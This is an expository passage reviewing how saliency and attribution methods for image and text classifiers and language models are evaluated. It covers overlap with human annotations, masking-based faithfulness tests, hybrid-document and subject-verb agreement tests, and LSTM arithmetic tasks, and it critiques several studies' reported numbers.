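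Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, from the *Shared Interest* group, later tested overlap on handwritten digits in *Explanation Alignment*, using a set-up where they knew what each network used. They placed a small coloured square in the corner of each image. For one convolutional network, the colour of the square in the training images matched the digit, so that every 0 had a red square and every 1 an orange one. For a second network, the colours were random. Both networks classified more than 98 percent of test images correctly when the colours matched the digits. When the colours were random, the first network's accuracy fell to 46 percent, which shows that it depended heavily on the square.

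They then computed IoU from vanilla gradients, with a threshold of one standard deviation above the mean.

| Network | Mean IoU with the digit | Mean IoU with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with random colours | 0.294 | 0.001 |
| Trained with matching colours | 0.087 | 0.222 |

The gradient maps highlighted the square in the network that used it and almost none of it in the other. Pointing-game scores, which check only the most salient pixel, show the same pattern. Because both networks have the same design and Bang and colleagues used one method and one threshold throughout, the comparison also meets the restriction in the *Shared Interest* appendix. However, the IoU with the digit was only 0.294 even for a network that had to read the digit, and an engineer who saw that number alone might conclude that the network was using another part of the image. The scores revealed the shortcut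 because there was a second network for comparison and because the shortcut was a solid square well away from the digit. Real shortcuts, such as a texture on the object itself, can lie inside the annotation, where no overlap score would reveal them.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a general link between overlap and faithfulness by correlating IoU with the insertion score. This score, which is related to removal tests, measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as pixels are added to a blank image, most salient first. The correlations were all positive but ranged from 0.24 for Grad-CAM on VGG-19 to 0.83 for gradient times input on the same network. Overlap therefore gives some information about this measure of faithfulness, but how much depends on the method.

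More recently, researchers have questioned whether overlap even measures plausibility well. Boggust and colleagues had already noted that a box or an outline records where an object is, but people may need to see less or more than that to recognise it. A dog's face is often enough to recognise a dog, while a round black object is recognisable as a hockey puck only when the ice rink is visible. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, presented in 2026, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues asked 24 participants to rate explanations of image classifiers on questions such as whether the explanation matched how they would have explained the class themselves. The researchers trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to steer a saliency method towards maps that people would rate highly. The resulting maps did not consistently cover the whole object, so the researchers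 infer that matching an object's outline may be an inadequate way to judge a map.

This inference relies on imperfect predictions of participants' ratings. On the question about one's own explanation, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with the participants' ratings, compared with 0.84 for an individual participant. The steering experiment also provides a small example of the conflict between the two standards. When the method ignored the classifier's output and followed only the predicted ratings, the rating for one image rose from 4.13 to 4.32 while a measure of faithfulness dropped from 0.098 to 0.033. For a second image, the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness hardly changed.

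## Text classification with convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks

The *Shared Interest* experiments could not separate the effects of the network, the data and the saliency method. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues varied them separately in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020). They trained three kinds of network on three tasks and applied the same six saliency methods to all nine combinations. The study is now dated, since its largest network, BERT, has 110 million parameters, while the language models that researchers explain today often have eight billion or more. But later comparisons mostly cover only transformers, so it remains one of the few sources on how the architecture affects saliency methods for text.

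### Three networks on three tasks

In the first task, e-SNLI, the network classifies pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The second task is to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, and the third is to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral. In all three data sets, annotators marked the words that justify the label. The table reports performance as F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes.

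| Task | Training texts | Words per text | Marked words | F1, convolutional | F1, LSTM | F1, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 27.4 | 5.3 | 0.768 | 0.793 | 0.892 |
| Movie reviews | 1,399 | 834.9 | 56.2 | 0.773 | 0.567 | 0.856 |
| Tweets | 21,983 | 20.5 | 10.0 | 0.730 | 0.727 | 0.781 |

Atanasova and colleagues trained a convolutional network with filters a few words wide, an LSTM that processes text in both directions, and BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text. They trained each network five times from different random starting weights. They tested three gradient-based methods (vanilla gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation) and three model-agnostic ones (occlusion, Shapley value sampling and LIME). Unfortunately, they did not include Integrated Gradients, which many people use on text.

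Testing each network on each task makes it possible to separate the effects of network and task. LIME, for example, did worse than random saliency for the LSTM on movie reviews, and much better than random for the convolutional network on e-SNLI. It also beat random saliency for the convolutional network on the same reviews and for the LSTM on e-SNLI, so neither the LSTM nor the long reviews alone can explain the failure.

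That LSTM had hardly learned its task, though. The reviews fall into two equally common classes, so a constant answer would score 0.333, as untrained networks do, and random guessing would score about 0.5. The LSTM's F1 of 0.567 is barely better. A saliency method can still describe such a network faithfully, but the result is weak evidence about recurrent networks that work. BERT had a problem with the reviews too, because it reads at most 512 tokens and the average review is longer.

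### Agreement with human annotation

Atanasova and colleagues measured five properties of each method. The first is the overlap with the marked words, which they scored by average precision. To compute it, they ranked the words from highest to lowest saliency. At each marked word, they calculated the share of words up to and including it that were marked. Average precision is the mean of these shares.

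Take the sentence "The acting was dull and the plot predictable", and suppose that annotators marked "dull" and "predictable". A saliency method ranks "dull" first, "plot" second, "predictable" third and the other words after that. At "dull" the share is 1/1. At "predictable" two of the first three words are marked, so the share is 2/3, and

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.83$$

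Another method might put "plot" and "acting" first and the two marked words third and fourth. Its average precision is $(1/3 + 2/4)/2 \approx 0.42$. Ranking the eight words at random gives 0.43 on average, so the second method does no better than chance, even though both marked words are in the top half of its list.

The mean over all texts is the mean average precision. It needs no threshold, so it avoids the discretisation problem of the overlap scores for images. But the chance score still depends on how many words people marked. Random saliency scores 0.573 on the tweets, where about half of the words are marked, 0.297 on e-SNLI and 0.079 on the movie reviews.

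### Confidence, masking and consistency

The second property, confidence indication, is how well the saliency scores predict the network's confidence. A saliency method can score the words once for each class. If the network is highly confident that a review is negative, "dull" should score high for "negative" and low for "positive". If the network is less confident, the two scores should be closer together. Atanasova and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts confidence from these differences, and reported its mean absolute error. Some networks are almost always confident, so a regression could achieve a low error by ignoring the saliency scores and predicting the average confidence. To prevent this, the researchers repeated low-confidence examples until every level of confidence was equally common.

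To measure faithfulness, they replaced the most salient 10 percent of the words with a mask token, then 20 percent, and so on up to all of them, and recorded F1 each time. If the top words matter, F1 falls early and the area under its curve is small. The paper's formula subtracts the F1 after masking from the original F1, so a larger area would be better. But in the results table, lower values are better, and the numbers only make sense as the area under the F1 curve itself. One can read them roughly as the average F1, in percent, over all levels of masking.

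Rationale consistency measures whether two networks with the same architecture but different weights produce more different saliency maps for the same text when their internal activations differ more. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the differences in saliency maps and the differences in activations. Some of the networks were trained and others had random weights, so that some pairs would work similarly and others would not. A high correlation may therefore partly reflect just the difference between trained and untrained networks.

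Dataset consistency applies the same idea to two texts and one network. Texts that produce similar activations should get similar saliency scores. Comparing all pairs would take too long, so Atanasova and colleagues used the 2,000 pairs with the most words in common and another 2,000 chosen at random.

### The composite scores

Each score in this table is the average of five properties, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The paper gives no formula for the rescaling, so comparing methods within a row is safer than comparing across rows. L2 and "mean" are two ways of combining a word's many gradient values into one score.

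| Network and task | Gradient times input, L2 | Gradient times input, mean | Vanilla gradient, L2 | LIME | Shapley sampling | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, e-SNLI | 0.881 | 0.576 | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.460 | 0.554 | 0.209 |
| Convolutional, reviews | 0.759 | 0.662 | 0.796 | 0.572 | 0.648 | 0.411 | 0.468 |
| Convolutional, tweets | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.631 | 0.681 | 0.630 | 0.594 | 0.384 |
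| LSTM, e-SNLI | 0.820 | 0.432 | 0.800 | 0.759 | 0.606 | 0.609 | 0.166 |
| LSTM, reviews | 0.685 | 0.481 | 0.583 | 0.233 | 0.605 | 0.589 | 0.343 |
| LSTM, tweets | 0.693 | 0.441 | 0.704 | 0.630 | 0.526 | 0.681 | 0.225 |
| BERT, e-SNLI | 0.796 | 0.364 | 0.781 | 0.809 | 0.479 | 0.523 | 0.201 |
| BERT, reviews | 0.676 | 0.432 | 0.687 | 0.604 | 0.481 | 0.323 | 0.517 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.754 | 0.307 | 0.696 | 0.553 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.185 |
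| Average of the nine | 0.744 | 0.479 | 0.728 | 0.601 | 0.567 | 0.538 | 0.300 |

A gradient-based method ranked first in seven of the nine settings. For the LSTM on tweets, guided backpropagation scored highest, with 0.720. LIME ranked first in the other two settings, BERT on e-SNLI and the convolutional network on tweets, with a gradient-based method second in both. The paper's conclusion that gradient-based methods are best for all three networks and all three tasks is therefore a little too strong.

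Gradients also require far less computation. For BERT on the movie reviews, Shapley value sampling took about 4,500 times as much as vanilla gradients. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the computation required for long texts as a limitation of SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-based methods.

All seven scores below random saliency, counting guided backpropagation, occurred on the movie reviews, and only one belongs to LIME. One reason is that random saliency scores suspiciously well on these texts. For the convolutional network, its rationale consistency is 0.426, although random scores should give a correlation near zero. Perhaps long reviews produce larger differences in both the activations and the saliency scores, whatever the method.

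The model-agnostic methods were generally the best at predicting the network's confidence. For the LSTM on e-SNLI, the error was 0.131 for Shapley value sampling and 0.145 for LIME, compared with 0.192 for the best gradient-based method. Atanasova and colleagues expected this, since the model-agnostic methods compute their scores from changes in that confidence.

They also report that occlusion had the highest rationale consistency for the LSTM on all tasks, and suggest that simple perturbations may suit recurrent networks best. The scores in their appendix support this only for the movie reviews, where occlusion scores 0.498. On e-SNLI, LIME scores slightly higher than occlusion (0.700 against 0.697), and on tweets, vanilla gradients score 0.667 against 0.454 for occlusion. The evidence for the claim about recurrent networks therefore comes mainly from the movie-review LSTM, which had barely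 learned its task.

A similar problem affects their claim that more accurate networks agree more with people. On e-SNLI, the best mean average precision is 0.624 for BERT, 0.600 for the convolutional network and 0.511 for the LSTM. On tweets, the convolutional network scores 0.816 and BERT 0.774, although BERT classifies tweets more accurately. Only a crossed design could reveal this difference, because with e-SNLI alone, BERT's explanations would have seemed the most plausible to people.

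Some of the agreement does not depend on training. On e-SNLI, vanilla gradients for the LSTM have a mean average precision of 0.502 with learned weights and 0.411 with random weights. Chance is 0.297, so the untrained network already has more than half of the trained network's advantage over chance.

The masking test is harder to use for comparing architectures than for comparing methods on the same network, because the area under the F1 curve depends on where the curve starts. On e-SNLI, BERT starts at 89 percent and the convolutional network at 77. Atanasova and colleagues found the convolutional network's explanations the most faithful for most methods and attribute this to its simple design, but its lower starting F1 may partly explain the result.

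### Norm or mean

As with the beer reviews, a gradient-based method scores each number in a word's list (its vector) separately. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the two usual ways of combining these scores. With $u_1, \dots, u_d$ for the scores of one word's $d$ components, they are

$$\omega_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_k, \qquad \omega_{L2} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_k^2}$$

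Suppose one word has four components with scores of 0.9, −0.8, 0.7 and −0.8, and another word scores 0.1 on all four. The second word ranks higher by mean (0.1 against 0) because the first word's positive and negative scores cancel, but the first word ranks much higher by norm (about 1.61 against 0.2). Summing absolute values, as Carter and colleagues did, avoids the cancellation.

The choice between the norm and the mean had a large effect. For the convolutional network on e-SNLI, gradient times input scored 0.881 with the norm but 0.576 with the mean, hardly better than LIME's 0.571. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words, but their results point to a different cause. In the same setting, vanilla gradients produce vectors just as long, yet they score 0.875 with the norm and 0.853 with the mean. Guided backpropagation drops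 from 0.875 to 0.403.

With the norm, vanilla gradients and guided backpropagation have identical scores on every property in that setting, so guided backpropagation's special rule seems to have changed the gradients little or not at all. The methods probably differ under averaging because of how they treat sign. Vanilla gradients, as Simonyan and colleagues defined them, use absolute values, which cannot cancel, while guided backpropagation keeps positive and negative values, which can. If so, the lower scores come from cancellation rather than averaging itself. The identical scores also mean that the study in effect tested fewer than three separate gradient-based methods.

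Still, the mean is not an arbitrary choice. For gradient times input, the sum over the components of a word is a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if zeros replaced the word's vector:

$$f(x) - f(x_{\text{without word}}) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}$$

The mean is this sum divided by $d$, so it ranks the words in the same order. Occlusion, which replaced words with zeros in this study, measures the left-hand side directly. The two methods have similarly low composite scores, averaging 0.479 and 0.538 over the nine settings. Although one is gradient-based and the other is model-agnostic, both are meant to measure the same thing.

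The norm cannot separate a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it, which probably explains why the mean predicts confidence better. For the convolutional network on movie reviews, gradient times input predicts confidence with an error of 0.160 using the norm and 0.071 using the mean, compared with 0.085 for Shapley value sampling. The norm is preferable for finding the words the network is sensitive to, but it cannot show which of them supported a "negative" prediction.

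For gradient times input, the choice between the norm and the mean matters more than the choice between gradient-based and model-agnostic methods. Switching from the norm to the mean lowers the average over the nine settings by 0.27, while switching from the norm version to LIME lowers it by 0.14. Guided backpropagation falls even more with the mean, from 0.74 to 0.40, but vanilla gradients barely change, with averages of 0.73 and 0.71. If Atanasova and colleagues had used only the mean, two of their three gradient-based methods would have ranked below all three model-agnostic ones, and they might have recommended LIME.

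*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) gives another reason not to settle permanently on one saliency method. It tests many configurations of the four most popular methods for text on classifiers that had learned to rely on particular giveaway words. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed as inferior exposed these words better than the supposedly superior ones.

### What an average of five properties can conceal

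LIME and averaged gradient times input have nearly the same composite score for the convolutional network on e-SNLI, but their component scores differ greatly.

| Property, convolutional network on e-SNLI | Gradient times input, L2 | Gradient times input, mean | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision (higher is better) | 0.580 | 0.435 | 0.466 | 0.297 |
| Error in predicted confidence (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.153 | 0.190 | 0.276 |
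| Area after masking (lower is better) | 31.6 | 47.1 | 56.2 | 56.1 |
| Rationale consistency (higher is better) | 0.816 | 0.136 | 0.790 | −0.003 |
| Dataset consistency (higher is better) | 0.399 | 0.171 | 0.000 | 0.018 |

LIME does no better than random saliency on the masking test. Its respectable composite score of 0.571 comes from its consistency between networks and its moderate scores on confidence and human agreement. LIME is therefore a poor choice here for finding which words the network needs, but the composite score does not show this. Averaged gradient times input does noticeably better on masking but is far less consistent.

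On the movie reviews, the composite ranking is even less informative about faithfulness. Vanilla gradients with the norm ranked first for both BERT and the convolutional network, with areas after masking of 49.05 and 49.04. Random saliency had 49.26, so by this test the method did about as well as choosing words at random. The comparison is rough because the paper reports one random figure per task, although the figure should depend on the network. Even so, a method can rank first in the composite without demonstrated faithfulness.

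The LSTM on movie reviews also has an unexpected top method, gradient times input. Its composite score of 0.685 is the highest, although its dataset consistency is −0.175, meaning that reviews the network processed similarly tended to get less similar explanations. Occlusion has a lower composite score but a dataset consistency of 0.429.

The composite score is also flawed in principle because it combines faithfulness with plausibility, or agreement with people, which makes up one fifth of the score. A method that describes the network badly can therefore make up for it by highlighting the words people expect. Atanasova and colleagues themselves found that networks with faithful explanations do not necessarily have explanations that agree with people. The separate results in the appendix are the more useful part of the study.

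The properties also work well as separate training targets. In a later chapter of *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, the doctoral thesis that reprints the study, Atanasova (2022) describes using faithfulness, dataset consistency and confidence indication as extra training signals for a network that selects its own explanations.

### Comparisons on language models in 2025 and 2026

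Newer studies disagree on which method is best. *PLEX* (2025) summarises two earlier comparisons. In one, gradient-based methods and layer-wise relevance propagation gave consistent results for BERT. In the other, on misogyny detection, SHAP and a related method that samples and masks words were more faithful than gradients.

e-SNLI itself reappears in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which tests explanations of a language model with 0.8 billion parameters on 100 examples. The methods that mask many combinations of words, namely LIME and two Shapley-based ones, were consistently more faithful than masking one word at a time. When the most salient words were gone, the probability of the model's answer fell by 0.664 with the best method, a new Shapley variant, and by 0.658 with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model. This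 fits the 2020 result for BERT on e-SNLI, where LIME beat occlusion clearly. It says nothing about gradients, because the comparison did not include any.

Atanasova and colleagues report a masking score of 56.05 (standard deviation 0.71) for Shapley value sampling with BERT on e-SNLI. They report the same two numbers for random saliency, so the match is probably a copying error, and the apparent conflict with the newer Shapley results may not be real.

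Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested gradient-based methods on two much larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their tasks include two sets of movie reviews, long ones from IMDb and single sentences from SST2. They began with an existing test that blanks out words at random, with probabilities set by the saliency scores, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. On IMDb with Llama, random saliency kept 80 words on average, while the gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21. As a result, random saliency scored 0.132 on how well the kept words preserve the output, and the best established method in that comparison scored 0.089.

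To make the test fair, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. They then repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 percent. All the methods now preserve the output better than random saliency on average, for both models, but none is clearly best. Most have an advantage only when more than half of the words remain. They cannot say whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words wrongly.

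The complementary test blanks out the salient words and measures how much the output changes. On SST2, random saliency did better than every established method for both models. In one model, it scored 0.466, compared with 0.435 for Integrated Gradients and 0.374 for vanilla gradients. Sentiment classification is about the easiest text task, and gradients looked strong on it in 2020. The result could mean that gradients have become less reliable in larger models, or that blanking out parts of a sentence disturbs these models so much that it hardly matters which words are removed.

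Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, has the highest average on this second test for both models. For one model, the scores are mostly below 1 on five data sets but range from 1.6 to 2.4 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM ranks fourth for that model. Huang and Chan also left out LIME and Shapley values, and they ran ReAGent, a model-agnostic method for language models, with reduced settings to save computing time.

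Other papers that introduce a method tend to find that it outperforms the alternatives. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports better faithfulness than its competitors on several models from DistilBERT to Llama-2, but the competitors on those models are all based on attention or activations, so the results don't show how it compares with gradient methods or LIME. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) reports a similar lead for its method, except on the Yelp reviews. Methods in this field often do best on most data sets but not on one, which is a good reason to test on several tasks, as Atanasova and colleagues did.

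Researchers have also become more careful about how they measure faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey point out that the several measures in use are not equivalent. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) compares six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and uses several faithfulness measures because earlier work had found that the measures disagree. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies four measures, including comprehensiveness (the effect of removing the top words) and sufficiency (the effect of keeping only those words), but uses only seven prompts for its six language models.

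Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that neither gradient-based nor model-agnostic methods can be trusted by default on a standard language model. They repeat the familiar point that gradients describe only tiny changes, and add that model-agnostic methods replace a word with something the model may never have seen in training. Madsen and colleagues work for a company that builds an alternative, a model trained with masked words from the start, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their objection to replacements still matters for the 2020 study, because BERT had seen mask tokens in its original training, while the convolutional network and the LSTM had not. The masking test may therefore have suited BERT better than the other two.

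## Recurrent networks on tasks where the relevant input is known

Masking changes the input, and human annotators may mark words that the network ignores. A task whose answer depends only on certain features avoids both problems, as long as a network that solves the task has used those features.

A network can sometimes answer correctly by using something that usually accompanies the intended evidence. Ordinary sentences contain many such shortcuts, which are almost absent from an arithmetic task.

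### Documents made from other documents

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, built a test of this kind for text classifiers. They trained networks to classify posts from 20 newsgroups by topic and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They split the test documents into sentences, shuffled them and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. If a network classifies a hybrid as "electronics", the word with the highest saliency score should come from an electronics post. A saliency method's score is the share of hybrids where this happens.

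The evidence in the hybrid test can differ from what people would mark. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a network probably learns to associate it with that topic. A human annotator did not mark it, but a method that finds it still gets credit.

The study covered a convolutional network and four recurrent ones: an LSTM, a gated recurrent unit (GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM), and a quasi-recurrent version of each. A quasi-recurrent network does most of its computation with convolutions. Its only recurrent part is a gated memory, which it updates as it moves through the text.

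The methods included LIMSSE, a new variant of LIME. Ordinary LIME switches off random words, which destroys the word order that these networks rely on. LIMSSE instead runs the network on 3,000 random stretches of one to six consecutive words and fits a linear model to the results.

The table gives the share of hits for the LSTM and the convolutional network. Its last column comes from a grammatical test that the next part explains.

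| Method | Reviews, LSTM | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional | Subject of the verb, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient, norm | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input, sum | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients, sum | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
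| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Random | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

On newsgroup posts, five methods tie at 0.89 for the convolutional network but range from 0.59 to 0.83 for the LSTM. Comparing them only on the convolutional network would have given no reason to prefer any of them.

The norm of the gradient does worst, scoring 0.79 for the convolutional network but hardly beating chance for the LSTM. Atanasova and colleagues got their best results with the norm, but hybrid documents contain strong evidence for several classes. Poerner and colleagues suspect that the norm fails on them because it ignores whether a word counts for or against the prediction. That can't be the whole explanation, since the norm ignores the sign in a convolutional network too. Max pooling may help there, because it passes the gradient back only to the words that produced the highest activations.

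The hybrid test is also rather coarse, because a method that picks the wrong word still scores a hit if that word is in the right sentence. Cell decomposition, a method designed for LSTMs, scored 0.80 on newsgroup hybrids with the quasi-recurrent LSTM, but only 0.51 when the top word had to be one a person had marked. Poerner and colleagues think it assigned scores to the wrong words within the network's five-word convolution window, an error the hybrid test would rarely detect. A sentence's origin is also an imperfect guide, since a positive review can contain a complaint.

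### A verb and its subject

Poerner and colleagues used subject-verb agreement as a harder test. In their example sentence, "the children with the telescope are home", the network reads the words before "are" and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. The right answer is plural, because the subject is "children".

A correct saliency map for the prediction "plural" must give its highest score to "children". "Telescope" is singular, so its score should be zero or below, and "the" and "with" should get scores near zero. If the network wrongly predicts a singular verb, the highest score should go to "telescope", the only singular noun. A method that always highlights the subject would therefore look excellent whenever the network was right, but it would explain the network's mistakes incorrectly.

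The networks were small, with 50 hidden units, and read Wikipedia sentences up to the verb. They made about 1.4 million correct predictions and 20,000 wrong ones. For the correct predictions, the main score, shown in the last column of the table, is how often a saliency method ranks the subject highest. Always choosing the word just before the verb would score 0.66 for the LSTM, because the subject is often there.

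By that standard LIMSSE, the best method on newsgroup hybrids, is nearly useless here. Its samples contain at most six words, so it cannot detect a connection between a verb and a subject further away. Occlusion is mediocre on the hybrids but joint first with LRP here. LIMSSE and occlusion are both model-agnostic, so knowing that a method is model-agnostic does little to predict how well it will do. Poerner and colleagues recommend LRP and DeepLIFT for both kinds of task, and LIMSSE only where short phrases decide the answer.

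### Adding and subtracting with one hidden unit

LRP's good results on recurrent networks depend on a choice about gates. An LSTM multiplies a signal by a gate, and the LRP rule for weighted sums does not determine how to divide the relevance of a product. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared several rules on a task with an exact answer. For a product $z_j = z_g \cdot z_s$ of a gate and a signal, with relevance $R_j$, two of the rules are

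$$\text{signal takes all: } R_g = 0,\; R_s = R_j \qquad\qquad \text{half each: } R_g = R_s = \tfrac{1}{2}R_j$$

Each step in the input sequence has two slots. At two randomly chosen steps, $a$ and $b$, the first slot holds a random number, $n_a$ and $n_b$ respectively. At every other step, the second slot holds a random number that the network must ignore. The target is the sum $n_a + n_b$ in one version of the task and the difference $n_a - n_b$ in the other. If $n_a$ is 0.9 and $n_b$ is 0.6, the difference is 0.3, and a correct saliency map assigns 0.9 to step $a$, −0.6 to step $b$ and zero to every other step.

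Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs on each version, each with a single hidden unit. On addition, gradient times input, occlusion, signal-takes-all LRP and contextual decomposition (which splits the LSTM's state into a part due to one word and a part due to the rest) were all nearly perfect, but their results differed on subtraction. The ideal values for the three columns below are 1, −1 and 100 percent.

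| Method, subtraction | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of scores on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| LRP, signal takes all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| LRP, half each | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |

Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on the order of the two numbers, and the network uses its gates to track that order. A gate takes input from every step, including the irrelevant ones, so any relevance assigned to a gate can end up on numbers that the answer does not depend on. This probably explains why the half-each rule does so badly. A rule that divides relevance in proportion to the values of gate and signal puts only 15 percent on the two relevant numbers, about as much as an even spread over the 13 or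 14 steps would. "LRP" results for an LSTM are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they treated the gates.

Occlusion fails for a different reason. Arras and colleagues suggest that removing one of the two numbers confuses the network, because every training sequence had both. But occlusion also gives high scores to the irrelevant steps. Each training step had a number in exactly one slot, so a step with two zeros was also new to the network. Arras and colleagues attribute contextual decomposition's poor results to saturated gates, which make its linear approximation inaccurate.

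They then tested the methods on a bidirectional LSTM that sorts movie-review sentences into five classes with 46.3 percent accuracy. The true evidence in these sentences is unknown, so they removed up to three words in order of saliency and measured how much accuracy fell. On a scale where random removal is 0 and occlusion is 100, signal-takes-all LRP scored 97, contextual decomposition 92, gradient times input 66 and squared gradients 35. Occlusion sets the top of the scale because it measures almost the same thing as the test, so its score is weak evidence of its accuracy. The score for contextual decomposition is more surprising, given its poor results on subtraction.

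Gradient times input, in contrast, did well on subtraction but much worse on reviews. It is exact for linear functions such as subtraction. Arras and colleagues therefore call their arithmetic test a "necessary (though not sufficient)" requirement.

### Agreement in language models

The networks in these experiments were small and trained for one task. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) tested larger models that predict the next word of any text: an LSTM with 162 million parameters, a quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) with 154 million and a transformer with 247 million. It compared only three gradient-based methods, vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and in each case multiplied the gradient by the input and summed over each word's vector.

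Two data sets concern the number of a verb, and two concern the gender of a pronoun. In "The bride examined the son for injuries because", a model that continues with "she" should have relied on "bride". Nouns that agree with the expected word are cues, and those that disagree are attractors. If the model predicts the expected number or gender, the saliency map passes when the highest-scoring cue scores above the highest-scoring attractor. If the model predicts the other number or gender, the attractor must score higher.

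A language model's prediction also depends on factors other than grammar. After "At the polling station people", the word "people" makes the verb plural, but "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing", so a map for "vote" could rightly highlight both. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced the model's last layer with a small classifier, called a probe, trained only to predict singular or plural (or the gender), so that the map explains only that prediction.

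The share of maps that pass is shown below. Random scores would pass about half the time.

| Model and method | Number, newspaper sentences | Number, constructed sentences | Gender, long documents | Gender, constructed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, vanilla gradients | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
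| QRNN, vanilla gradients | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
| QRNN, Integrated Gradients | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
| Transformer, vanilla gradients | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

For the LSTM, vanilla gradients do worse than chance on all four data sets. SmoothGrad is always best for the transformer, while Integrated Gradients is usually best for the QRNN. Ding and Koehn report that both methods always beat vanilla gradients, but SmoothGrad does not for the QRNN on long documents. The 0.669 in that column also looks wrong, because it is higher than both results it averages (0.638 and 0.546). Their weighted average is about 0.61, which still beats SmoothGrad.

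The transformer's advantage is largest on the long documents. Ding and Koehn suspect this is because the gradient fades over many time steps in the two recurrent models. Architecture is not the only factor, however. When they trained a three-layer QRNN to imitate the four-layer one, the pass rate of Integrated Gradients on the constructed number sentences rose from 0.797 to 0.981. Removing one layer raised the pass rate more than switching from the QRNN to the transformer did.

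They count all this as plausibility, and measure faithfulness separately by checking whether maps stay the same when they should. For instance, replacing "nun" and "son" with "woman" and "boy" should hardly change the scores. On such gender sentences, SmoothGrad's maps before and after the swap had a correlation of about 0.76 on the transformer, but only about 0.2 on the QRNN. Low consistency is evidence against faithfulness, but high consistency is weaker evidence for it, because a method that always highlighted the second word would also be consistent.

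### Did the network use the intended word?

All three studies assume that one can tell from a network's answer which inputs it used. This is easy to defend for subtraction because the numbers are random, so no other step gives any information about them. A network that ignored one of the numbers could do no better than guess its average, which would give a mean squared error of about 0.02. Arras and colleagues kept only networks with an error below 0.0001, and tested them on longer sequences than those used in training.

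The assumption is much weaker for agreement. In "the link provided by the editor above", both nouns are singular, so a network can predict "encourages" correctly from either. LIMSSE gave its highest score to "editor". That may be an error by LIMSSE, or the network may have used the nearer noun.

The language models tested by Ding and Koehn did not reliably match the verb to its subject. They predicted the expected verb number in 82 to 92 percent of cases on newspaper sentences, but in only 56 to 60 percent on constructed sentences, which place a misleading noun between the subject and the verb. Much of their success on ordinary text could therefore come from other nouns that happen to agree with the subject.

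In one of their examples, the text "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery" needs a singular verb because the subject is "fact". A smaller version of the transformer correctly chose the singular, but all three methods gave their highest score to "recovery". A test that accepts only the subject would reject all three maps, which would be a mistake if the model did use "recovery". The test by Ding and Koehn counts every singular noun as a cue, so it would accept the maps even if the model used "fact".

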